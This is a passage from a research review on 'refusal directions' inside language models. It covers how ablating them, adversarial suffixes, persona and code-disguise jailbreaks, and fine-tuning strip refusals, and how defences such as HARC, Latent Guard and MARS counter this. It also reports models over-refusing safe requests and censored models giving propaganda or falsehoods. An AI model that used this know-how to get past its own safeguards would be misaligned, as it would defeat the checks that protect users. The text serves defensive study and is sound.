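The ablation test does not establish what a direction represents, because removing either a representation of danger or a tendency to say "I cannot" could stop a model from refusing. Identifying what the direction represents requires a further experiment in which the possible meanings predict different behaviour, such as reply inversion.

What a direction represents depends on the token position as well as the contrast set. Researchers can obtain both of Zhao and colleagues' directions from the same harmful and harmless requests by changing only the token. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) adopts this distinction, taking its directions from the template tokens because refusal is expected there. The contrast set can also make two directions look more alike than they are. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.977 between refusal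 and harmfulness at the instruction token, but the two directions came from overlapping sets of requests, so that figure is weak evidence about the model. Within the model's written reasoning, where the sets overlapped less, the similarity was 0.49.

A low cosine can also be misleading. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extracted one refusal direction from the prompt and another from the reply. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine between the two directions was 0.10, about the same as Zhao and colleagues' figure for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2. Two directions for supposedly the same property can therefore be as far apart as directions for two different properties, simply because they come from different tokens. The angle also varies with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in later layers.

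Behavioural evidence is more informative than these angles. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts already registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer. The study also transferred activations from a harmful request into a harmless task about software vulnerabilities. The model began with something like a refusal, then explained how developers could repair the flaws. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed the weights most involved in producing harmful content. The model then produced far less of it but could still refuse harmful requests, detect them and explain why they were harmful.

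Refusal seems to depend on the judgement of harm in different ways in different models. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests with opposite moral verdicts, copied parts of the activations from one request to the other, and measured how far refusal and moral judgement shifted. In OLMo-3, copying sixteen directions related to morality reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so the wider moral content added nothing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered the accuracy of its moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%, so the refusal direction must affect more than the wording of Llama's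 replies.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that harmfulness can be read from the middle layers of a multilingual model, while the largest changes that accompany refusal occur in the late layers. Those changes are almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer. Some later computation must therefore turn the judgement into a refusal, and an attack could interrupt that computation without altering the judgement.

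### Defences that use the harmfulness direction

Zhao and colleagues found that some *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Their detector, Latent Guard, checks whether the model's activations lie closer to those of harmful or harmless requests, regardless of whether the model is about to refuse. On prompts that use persuasion to get harmful answers from Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful requests. The harmfulness signal also changed little after the researchers trained a model to accept harmful instructions.

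Latent Guard leaves the model unchanged, whereas Chua and colleagues trained the model so that the harmfulness and refusal signals appear together, a method they call Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC). They first examined successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harmfulness signal in place but suppressed refusal. Reworded requests did the reverse, and requests disguised as code activated neither signal. Once the model began writing a harmful reply, both signals returned, strongly for personas and reworded requests and more weakly for code, but too late to change the course of the reply.

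HARC therefore trains on activations from both the prompt and the reply. For the prompt, let h be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and let r be the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. The training penalties are

harmful request: max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r)

harmless request: max(0, h) + max(0, r)

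A harmful request with h = 0.6 and r = 0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. The model already represents the request as harmful, so the whole penalty comes from the weak refusal signal. The penalty is zero for a harmful request when both cosines are at least 0.5, and for a harmless request when neither is positive. HARC applies the same formulas to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions extracted from replies.

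One further term trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and another penalises changes to its token probabilities on harmless ones. Training adjusts a set of added weights about 1% of the model's size. It also shifts the directions, so Chua and colleagues extract them again every 200 steps and blend the new ones with the old.

Despite the method's name, its formulas penalize the two signals separately and contain no term that links them, so a model could satisfy both penalties without using one signal to produce the other. The two directions became more alike in the trained layers, which is consistent with a link but does not prove that harmfulness now triggers refusal.

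Chua and colleagues tested HARC against reworded requests, persuasion, layered fictional scenes and requests disguised as code. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the researchers rescaled the average so that 0 is safest and 1 is full compliance. They call this average severity an attack success rate, although it doesn't measure the share of requests answered. The table also gives the share of safe XSTest questions that each model refused. Circuit Breakers and RepBend are earlier defences that change a model's activations on harmful inputs.

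| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: harm score | Llama 3.1 8B: safe questions refused | Qwen2.5 7B: harm score | Qwen2.5 7B: safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Example refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
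| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

RepBend had lower harm scores than HARC on both models, but it achieved them by refusing almost everything. HARC cut the harm scores by more than three quarters, reduced needless refusals and barely changed average performance on five capability benchmarks. Preference optimisation after HARC lowered Llama's harm score further, to 0.015, but raised Qwen's to 0.260.

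Llama trained with only the two further terms had an average harm score of 0.233 across three of the attacks, and adding the direction penalties reduced it to 0.120. For Qwen, the penalties reduced the score from 0.400 to 0.173. None of the variants used random directions in place of the extracted ones, so the comparison does not show that these particular directions were needed. Adding penalties on the reply to those on the prompt did not improve robustness on average, but it did reduce needless refusals.

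Requests disguised as code remained the hardest case. HARC lowered their score only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the missing harmfulness signal, since HARC can only strengthen a judgement that the model already makes. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average score over all four attacks fell from 0.618 to 0.064. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 it fell from 0.523 to 0.148, but refusals on CoCoNot, a second test of needless refusal, rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

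In all these tests, the attacker can only write prompts. When Chua and colleagues allowed changes to the weights, fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples undid the defence. They did not test an ablation attack. HARC may make a model more vulnerable to ablation, because removing one of two closely aligned directions also removes much of the other.

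## One refusal direction or many

The 2024 procedure compared many candidate vectors and kept one, so its success does not show that a model has only one refusal direction. Researchers have since found other directions that control refusal, some of them perpendicular to the original. They disagree about whether many signals feed one internal control or a model has several mechanisms that can each lead it to refuse. This matters for safety because a defence built around one direction protects only the refusals that depend on it.

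### Searching by gradient descent

Difference-in-means extracts a vector from activations, and researchers then test what the vector does. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, worked the other way round. They specified the effects that a refusal direction should have and searched for a vector that produces them. The search starts from a random vector r and leaves the model's weights fixed. Gradient descent then adjusts r, step by step, to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

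L = w₁ · L(ablation) + w₂ · L(addition) + w₃ · L(retain)

- The ablation loss is low if the model answers harmful requests when r is removed.
- The addition loss is low if the model refuses harmless requests when r is added.
- The retain loss is low if removing r leaves the model's token probabilities on harmless requests unchanged.

The first two losses turn the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency into training targets, so only results on new requests count as evidence. Wollschläger and colleagues tested seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on separate benchmarks. Removing the new directions stopped refusals about as well as removing the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the attack success rates were 79.9% and 78.6%, respectively.

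The new directions had smaller side effects. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, while removing the new directions lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4. The drop was 40% smaller on average, with reductions ranging from 10% in Qwen2.5 3B to 61% in Qwen2.5 14B. Some of the original drop therefore came from other content in the difference-in-means vector rather than from the loss of refusal.

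The search depended partly on the older method, because its target answers and refusals were generated by the same models under interventions on the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets for every search may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Concept cones

The same method can search for a whole region of directions. Take N perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N of length one. The cone they span contains every combination

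r = a₁b₁ + … + a_N b_N, where no a is negative and at least one is positive.

A cone of directions is a *concept cone* for refusal if every direction in it mediates refusal, meaning that adding the direction makes refusal more likely and removing it stops refusals without disrupting answers to harmless requests. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between the perpendicular basis vectors b₁ and b₂.

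The coefficients cannot be negative because the contributions from b₁ and b₂ could then cancel. Suppose activations on harmful requests have a component of 3 along both b₁ and b₂. Along the direction halfway between them, the component is 6/√2, or about 4.2. Along b₁ − b₂ it is zero, so removing that direction leaves these activations unchanged.

Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped sharply at the fifth dimension. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, possibly because their activations have more room for separate directions (5,120 numbers in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B). Causing refusals was easier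 than stopping them, and even in the larger Qwen2.5 cones, nearly every sampled direction caused refusals when added. The number of dimensions therefore depends on which test the directions have to pass and how reliably they have to pass it.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, fitted cones in three models using stored activations instead of interventions. The gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank steeply after the first basis vector, and by the third dimension, the weakest sampled directions had almost no gap. These results suggest that most of the readable signal lies along one direction, but they do not refute the earlier cones because they concern only how readable the directions are.

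### Why perpendicular directions can affect each other

Removing one of two perpendicular directions from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged at first, but later layers compute their updates from the altered activation, and those updates can change the other component. Suppose an activation is (2, 1, 10), where the first number is the component along direction u, the second is the component along direction v, and the third stands for everything else. If the next layer adds the first number to the second, the v component becomes 3. If u is removed before that layer, the first number is 0 and the v component stays at 1.

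| Intervention | Before the layer | After the layer | Cosine with v after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 10) | (2, 3, 10) | 0.28 |
| Remove u | (0, 1, 10) | (0, 1, 10) | 0.10 |

Removing one direction from a model can weaken another, even when the two are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that removing either one reduced the other in later layers.

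They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions u and v are *representationally independent* if removing either one leaves the other equally well represented at every layer considered:

cos(x, v) = cos(x with u removed, v)

cos(x, u) = cos(x with v removed, u)

Here x is the activation at a given layer, and "with u removed" means that u has also been ablated at all earlier layers. A fourth loss penalises departures from these equations, so the search finds directions that are only approximately independent.

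Wollschläger and colleagues searched for five refusal directions one at a time, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of those already found. They found several whose removal stopped refusals far more often than removing a random vector did, although later directions tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the difference-in-means direction did. Removing difference-in-means vectors from several layers together did not produce a similar gain. The researchers conclude that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

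Text alone can also affect one of these directions. Adversarial suffixes optimised to suppress the first independent direction reduced it and got harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. But the suffixes were also optimised to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, so the direction may not account for all of their success.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models can decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues extracted directions for eleven categories of refusal. Some concern harmful or sensitive content, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Others concern requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a human being. The final category came from XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals.

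In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions varied widely, and nearly half of the 55 pairs were above 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime had a similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and XSTest were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Directions from different samples of the same category had average similarities of at least 0.97, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences between categories.

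Joad and colleagues then added each direction while Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B answered 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of both kinds, whichever direction they used. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording. When asked how to steal from an old lady, the model objected that it was only an AI under one direction and replied that it did not understand under another. The paper describes the directions as a single control knob that produces different styles of refusal.

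Strong steering hides some differences between the directions because almost every prompt ends in a refusal. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 47% of harmless prompts with the direction for incomplete requests and all of them with the direction for crime. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had no visible effect even at full strength, leaving refusal rates at about half.

The categories differed more when the researchers removed one direction derived from safety refusals and measured the share of requests that each model still refused.

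| Category of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Help with crimes | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Treats the model as human | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| No determinate answer | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Exceeds the model's abilities | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Incomplete | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Refusals of harmful requests nearly disappeared, but 30% to 50% of the requests in most non-safety categories were still refused. The Gemma results are the most informative because the researchers selected the 47 requests in each category from those that Gemma originally refused. They reused these requests for the other models, so a low refusal rate in another model may partly reflect requests that it never refused in the first place. The classifier also counted some clarifying questions and statements of inability as refusals, although a text-only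 model would have to say that it cannot transcribe a recording even if it had no refusal mechanism.

Directions from single categories often transferred poorly. In Gemma, removing the crime direction stopped 14% of refusals across all categories, and none of the other ten directions stopped more than 4%. Joad and colleagues report that removing a direction built from a mixture of categories stopped 81% in Gemma and 87% in Qwen, which they take as evidence of a shared core. Their detailed results support this less clearly. Directions from equal mixtures of the categories averaged only 46% in Gemma and 35% in Qwen, and the 87% for Qwen matches the result for a contrast set drawn from a single dataset. The choice of prompts therefore seems to matter as well as the range of categories, and poor transfer alone is weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

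The paper's other evidence for a shared core comes from sparse autoencoders. For each of eleven categories, the researchers listed the 1,000 features in Gemma most associated with refusal at each of three layers. At each layer, nearly 900 features appeared on all eleven lists. Lists this long may include many features that barely distinguish refused from answered requests, which would inflate the overlap.

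### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two reasons for refusing, using more closely matched prompts, in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and format. The first prompt asks about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, and the second asks for something unsafe or private. For example, the two might ask for the phone numbers of an invented person and a real private person. The other two prompts are controls, one for each of the first two, with the reason to refuse removed. All six models had to refuse the first two prompts and answer both controls. The models were versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without further training in both kinds of refusal.

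Son and colleagues computed one direction from the knowledge pairs and another from the safety pairs. At the layer where the two were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, much higher than for many pairs of categories in Joad and colleagues' study. Matching probably explains part of the difference, because it removes unrelated variation in topic. Matching may also exaggerate the overlap, because if a model treats any request for a person's phone number as a privacy matter, it may refuse the question about the invented person partly for safety reasons.

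The paper also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction halfway between them. This adds no evidence beyond the cosine. Any two unit vectors with cosine c each have a projection of √((1 + c)/2) onto the direction halfway between them, so even perpendicular directions would give 0.71.

A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls classified the knowledge pairs with 81 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on the knowledge pairs reached only 58 to 63% on the safety pairs, where chance is 50%. The safety probe seems to detect a more general refusal signal, while the knowledge probe seems to rely more on something specific, perhaps whether the thing named exists.

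Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", in which the model first commits to refusing and later determines the reason. Near the output, the common direction promotes words such as "sorry", and the difference between the two directions separates words of uncertainty from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The part specific to knowledge refusals becomes pronounced only in the last layers. However, the uneven transfer between probes appears from the early layers, so the model has some information about the kind of refusal well before the supposed second stage.

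Adding either direction generally made the models refuse control prompts more often, strongly in the retrained Llama and weakly in the retrained Gemma. Adding only the part specific to one kind of refusal changed the reason the model gave for refusing. These behavioural tests added directions but did not remove them, so they do not show that both kinds of refusal need the common direction.

### Several directions, one mechanism?

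Steering cannot show whether refusal depends on one shared control or on several mechanisms that can each cause it. Strengthening the shared control or any one of the mechanisms would make the model refuse.

Finding a concept cone also does not settle whether a model has one refusal direction or many. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation's components along b₁ and b₂ add up to more than 4. A harmful request has a component of 3 along each, for a total of 6. Removing either direction lowers the total to 3, and the model answers. A harmless request has zero along both, and adding 5 along either makes the model refuse. Both directions therefore pass the ablation and addition tests, even though refusal depends only on the sum.

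The gain from removing several directions together has the same problem. If three components each contribute 3, the total is 9. Removing one leaves 6, which still causes a refusal, but removing two leaves 3, which does not. The components can also be representationally independent, because that criterion tests whether signals affect each other, not whether a later step combines them. Wollschläger and colleagues' results therefore show that refusal has several separable inputs, but their claim of distinct mechanisms needs more evidence.

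Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that behaviour cannot reveal a unique direction. For small interventions, adding a vector v changes the model's output scores by approximately Jv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If Jz = 0 for some nonzero vector z, adding any multiple of z to v leaves Jv unchanged, so infinitely many vectors can have the same effect.

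The experiment tested the idea on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, but not on refusal. Vectors from two extraction methods had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the resulting trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The scores could also be this close because neither vector changed the trait much, so the mathematical argument is more convincing than the experiment.

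Removing one kind of refusal while leaving another mostly intact is better evidence that refusal has several mechanisms. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to reveal its system prompt. The model initially refused every request of both kinds. Removing 250 sparse-autoencoder features associated with harm cut harmful-request refusals to 55% and left system-prompt refusals at 100%. Removing 250 features associated with questions about the model itself cut system-prompt refusals to 35% and left harmful-request refusals at 95%. Most of the lost system-prompt refusals became evasions, so the model still disclosed little.

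Even this result could come from two detectors that feed one control, since switching off one detector would not stop the refusals that the other triggers. Khindkar and Povarova favour separate circuits because the two sets of features take effect at different depths, but they tested only one model family, with 10 to 20 prompts per category. Another of their experiments fits a shared control with different styles of refusal. Adding the harm direction to questions about the system prompt raised safety vocabulary from 2.6 to 10.4 terms per hundred tokens, while the model still refused most of the questions.

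A more decisive test is whether any one direction can stop every kind of refusal. In Gemma, Joad and colleagues' most effective kind of mixed direction stopped an average of 96% of content-related refusals but only 35% of refusals of unclear or impossible requests. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 73% and 52%. These results suggest that refusals of harmful requests largely share one mechanism, while other refusals rely on partly separate ones. Difference-in-means may have failed to isolate a mechanism common to all refusals, so a gradient search across all the categories would be a stronger test.

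Mistaken refusals may be another exception. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of legitimate tasks, such as translating an alarming sentence. The average direction for these refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17, and it varied from task to task. Removing the harmful-refusal direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones.

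### Predictions for ablation tests and defences

If refusal has one shared control, removing the right direction should stop refusals of every kind. Removing only the part of a direction that is specific to one category should change how refusals are worded but not how often the model refuses. A defence that protects the shared control would cover every category, but an attack that defeated this defence would expose them all.

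If refusal has several mechanisms, removing one direction should leave some refusals intact, and which ones survive should depend on why the model refuses. A model trained to withstand the removal of one direction could then remain vulnerable to the removal of another. Its developers might also mistake an existing mechanism for a product of their training, so they need to measure refusals under ablation before and after training.

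Under either reading, testing a defence only with difference-in-means can overstate its strength, because that method may miss a direction that training has hidden. Gradient descent searches directly for directions that affect refusal, so it is a stricter check, particularly if developers repeat it on the defended model and include several kinds of refusal.

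## Refusal in other languages, in speech and images, and on political topics

The 2024 experiments used harmful requests in English text. Other researchers have since studied refusal in a different language, medium or topic. They extracted directions and then removed or added them, but none took the method's third step of training a model to keep refusing after its refusal direction is removed.

### Transfer between languages

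In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a direction from one language controls refusal in another. They machine-translated the 2024 requests into 13 languages and repeated the original extraction in several of them, using a separate list of refusal openers for each. They then removed each direction while models answered 572 harmful requests in each of the 14 languages.

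Before any intervention, Gemma 2 9B answered fewer than 8% of the harmful requests in every language except Yoruba, where it answered 57%. Removing the refusal direction extracted from English requests raised this share sharply in the other languages and to 87% in Yoruba. Directions extracted from German, Chinese and Thai requests worked about as well. Adding the English direction cut the share to zero in most languages but only to 28% in Yoruba. Removing the German direction also stops refusals in Chinese, so that direction is unlikely to represent only the opening words of a German refusal.

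The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which helps to explain the transfer. Wang and colleagues suggest that models refuse less reliably outside English because harmful and harmless requests form less distinct groups there. Their measurements support this only partly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the groups were less distinct in German (a score of 0.22) than in Yoruba (0.32) or English (0.50), yet the model answered under 4% of harmful requests in German and 83% in Yoruba.

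*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports similar transfer between English and Chinese in models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

Yoruba was the only language in the 2025 study that was clearly low-resource, meaning that it has little text and few tools for training models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the removal and addition tests on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

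| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| From English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| From Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| From Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| From Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The model already answered most Bashkir and Tajik requests, so the raw percentages hide how much each direction did. Ivanova therefore calculates the share of the remaining refusals that removal stopped:

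Δ = (share answered after − share answered before) / (1 − share answered before)

On Tajik requests, Δ is (0.991 − 0.920) / 0.080, or about 0.89, for the English direction and zero for the Tajik direction. The Bashkir direction made the model refuse more Bashkir requests than before. Ivanova concludes that the Tajik and Bashkir directions do not reliably control refusal in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, because by the same formula its direction stopped 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. Its failure in Tajik is hard to interpret because the model refused only 8% of Tajik requests to begin with.

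The choice of layer may also matter. The Bashkir and English directions were almost perpendicular at the layer used for extraction but more alike several layers later. The study covers one model, and no native speaker checked the translations.

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) uses the English refusal direction to restore missing refusals. When an activation's component along this direction is below a set minimum, the method raises it to that minimum. Llama 3.1 70B went from refusing none of the harmful requests in Yoruba and Igala, two languages spoken in Nigeria, to refusing all of them. Smaller models also refused more, but a manual check found that most of these refusals were statements that the model did not understand the language. Llama 3 8B also began to refuse nearly all harmless requests.

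In Arabic, the same method lowered refusals by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 10 in Qwen2.5 7B. Faruna attributes this to a mismatch between the English and Arabic representations. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that removing the English direction stopped refusals in Arabic. Faruna tested only addition, and only on direct requests.

### Spoken requests

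An audio language model joins a speech encoder to an existing text model through a module called a projector. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, investigated which of these parts the model relies on to refuse spoken requests. They used a synthetic voice to read 588 harmful prompts from 14 categories, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how security teams contain it.

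The researchers extracted one direction at the projector and one at each of several layers of the text model. They removed each direction only where it was extracted, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction at every layer. The researchers' refusal margin compares the model's scores for openers such as "Sorry" with its scores for openers such as "Sure", and a higher margin means a stronger tendency to refuse.

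In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25. Removing the projector's direction lowered it by only 0.013. The model was still using the audio, since blanking the encoder's output lowered the margin by 4.7. The table lists the controls for the layer-16 result.

| Control | Change in margin | Explanation under test |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | At most 0.02 either way | The procedure itself lowers the margin |
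| Directions between two harmless groups | 0.47 on average, 1.89 at most, either way | Any contrast between groups of prompts has this effect |
| Four unseen harm categories, 238 pairs | −7.10 | The direction represents the topics it came from |
| Thirteen categories, each held out in turn, 584 pairs | −7.53 | The result depends on which categories are held out |
| Direction refitted with naturally worded harmless prompts | −1.79 | The direction represents the wording of the prompts |

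Random directions are a weak control for ablation, so the first row rules out little more than a fault in the procedure. Contrasting two harmless groups is a stricter control because it produces a real difference-in-means direction from groups that don't differ in harmfulness. Ablating that direction had a small effect on average, but the result was ambiguous under the rule Foo and Lee had set in advance.

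The held-out categories show that the direction works on new topics, but they cannot rule out an effect of wording, because all the harmless prompts came from templates while the harmful ones were ordinary requests. When the researchers replaced the templates with natural questions from XSTest, the effect shrank by three quarters, from −7.10 to a magnitude of 1.79. This was slightly smaller than the largest effect of a direction between two harmless groups. Much of the original effect may therefore come from how the prompts were phrased, and Foo and Lee call the direction "refusal-linked" instead of claiming that it represents harm.

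A direction from written prompts reproduced 99% of the effect on spoken ones, which suggests that the audio model largely reuses the text model's direction. A direction from spoken prompts reproduced 73% of the effect on written ones. At layer 8, the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but removing it there changed the margin by only −0.10, so a property can be readable at a layer where it is not controllable.

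Lowering the margin did not always change the reply. The table compares the four models that the researchers tested on held-out categories.

| Model | Average margin before | Change after removal | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 may have kept refusing because their margins started so high that a drop of this size would probably leave them positive. The margins and the changes come from separate runs, so the comparison is rough. Foo and Lee also tested adding the direction, which raised the margin on harmless prompts by 7.24.

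### Text directions for images and video

Models that accept images also usually inherit their refusals from a text model, and harmful images are harder to collect for training than harmful text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) therefore extracts refusal directions from text alone and strengthens them while models process images.

The researchers first amplified each activation's component along the refusal direction. Models refused more harmful images but often refused safe ones too, and steering at one layer of Gemma 3 4B made it refuse 96% of safe images. Image activations shared a component along the refusal direction, whatever the image showed. To correct for this, the researchers averaged the activations for randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content, and measured the component from that average. This method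 resembles mean-reset ablation.

The MARS method steers towards refusal only when the corrected component is positive. It limits the size of each step using the activation's distance from the average activations for harmful and harmless text. The table shows how often five models refused to caption images.

| Model | Unsafe images, before | Unsafe images, with MARS | Safe images, with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
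| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% |

Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99% of safe images. MARS also raised refusals of harmful videos paired with harmless-sounding prompts, from 29% to 88% in Qwen3-VL but only from 5% to 12% in InternVL. Accuracy on MMMU, a test of academic questions about images, barely changed in four models but fell from 51% to 38% in Qwen3.5.

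D'Incà and colleagues tested only adding a direction, so their results show that a text direction can make a model refuse harmful images, but not that the model needs this direction to refuse them. MARS offers no protection against an ablation attack, because it runs alongside the model and anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

### Detecting a political topic and routing it to a response

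Many Chinese models refuse or evade questions that are sensitive for the Chinese government, or distort the answers. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, uses this behaviour to separate detection from routing. *Detection* means that a model's activations distinguish a sensitive topic from others. *Routing* is the learned process that uses this information to select a type of response, such as a factual answer, a refusal or propaganda.

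Frank's contrast set had 24 prompts on topics such as Tiananmen and Tibet and 24 matched controls. Probes separated the two groups perfectly in all nine models, but this is weak evidence because, with only 48 prompts and thousands of dimensions, a probe can also perfectly separate randomly labelled groups. Probes trained on five topics and tested on a sixth provide better evidence. They were 94 to 100% accurate at the best layer of each of eight models.

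Models that detected the topics about equally well responded very differently. Asked in Chinese, Qwen2.5 7B gave propaganda in 94% of its replies and never refused, while GLM-4 9B answered accurately 88% of the time. A test that counts only refusals would miss Qwen's censorship. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models also often state falsehoods on such topics but sometimes answer correctly, so the models still contain the knowledge.

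Frank's earlier paper infers routing from behaviour, and the follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), looks for the attention heads that perform it. In Qwen3 8B, one head in a middle layer seems to start the routing, and disabling it weakened the refusal signal from five of the six later heads tested. But routing does not depend on a single head. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, disabling the corresponding head left 32 of 33 refusals of harmful requests in place, while disabling ten heads across several layers left 8.

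### Political censorship and safety refusals

Frank also compared the political direction with a safety refusal direction extracted from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In four of five models, the cosine similarity was around 0.05 at most layers. In GLM-4 9B it reached 0.93 in an early layer, but fell to 0.16 there with a broader set of political prompts. Small contrast sets were especially misleading. For Yi 1.5 9B, the similarity was 0.83 with eight safety pairs but 0.06 with 120.

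A low cosine does not show that the two kinds of refusal work independently. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) extracted a direction from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 for "thought suppression", in which a reasoning model skips its written reasoning. Political prompts had the highest average component along this direction, but harmful prompts also scored higher than harmless ones.

Frank then removed the political direction from four models and reports that three gave accurate answers. But across GLM-4 9B, a small DeepSeek-R1 model and Phi-4-mini, accurate replies rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32 (46.9% to 53.1%), and evasive replies fell from six to four.

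In the fourth model, Qwen3 8B, refusals stopped but only 1% of replies were accurate. In 39% of replies, the model described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank attributes this to the model's political direction also carrying factual knowledge. However, the intervention was stronger than directional ablation, which sets the component to zero. It subtracted between 2 and 20 times the component, which reverses it. With a factor of 8, for example, a component of 3 becomes −21. Some of the errors may come from pushing activations outside their normal range, although intervening on the safety direction never made the model describe the wrong event.

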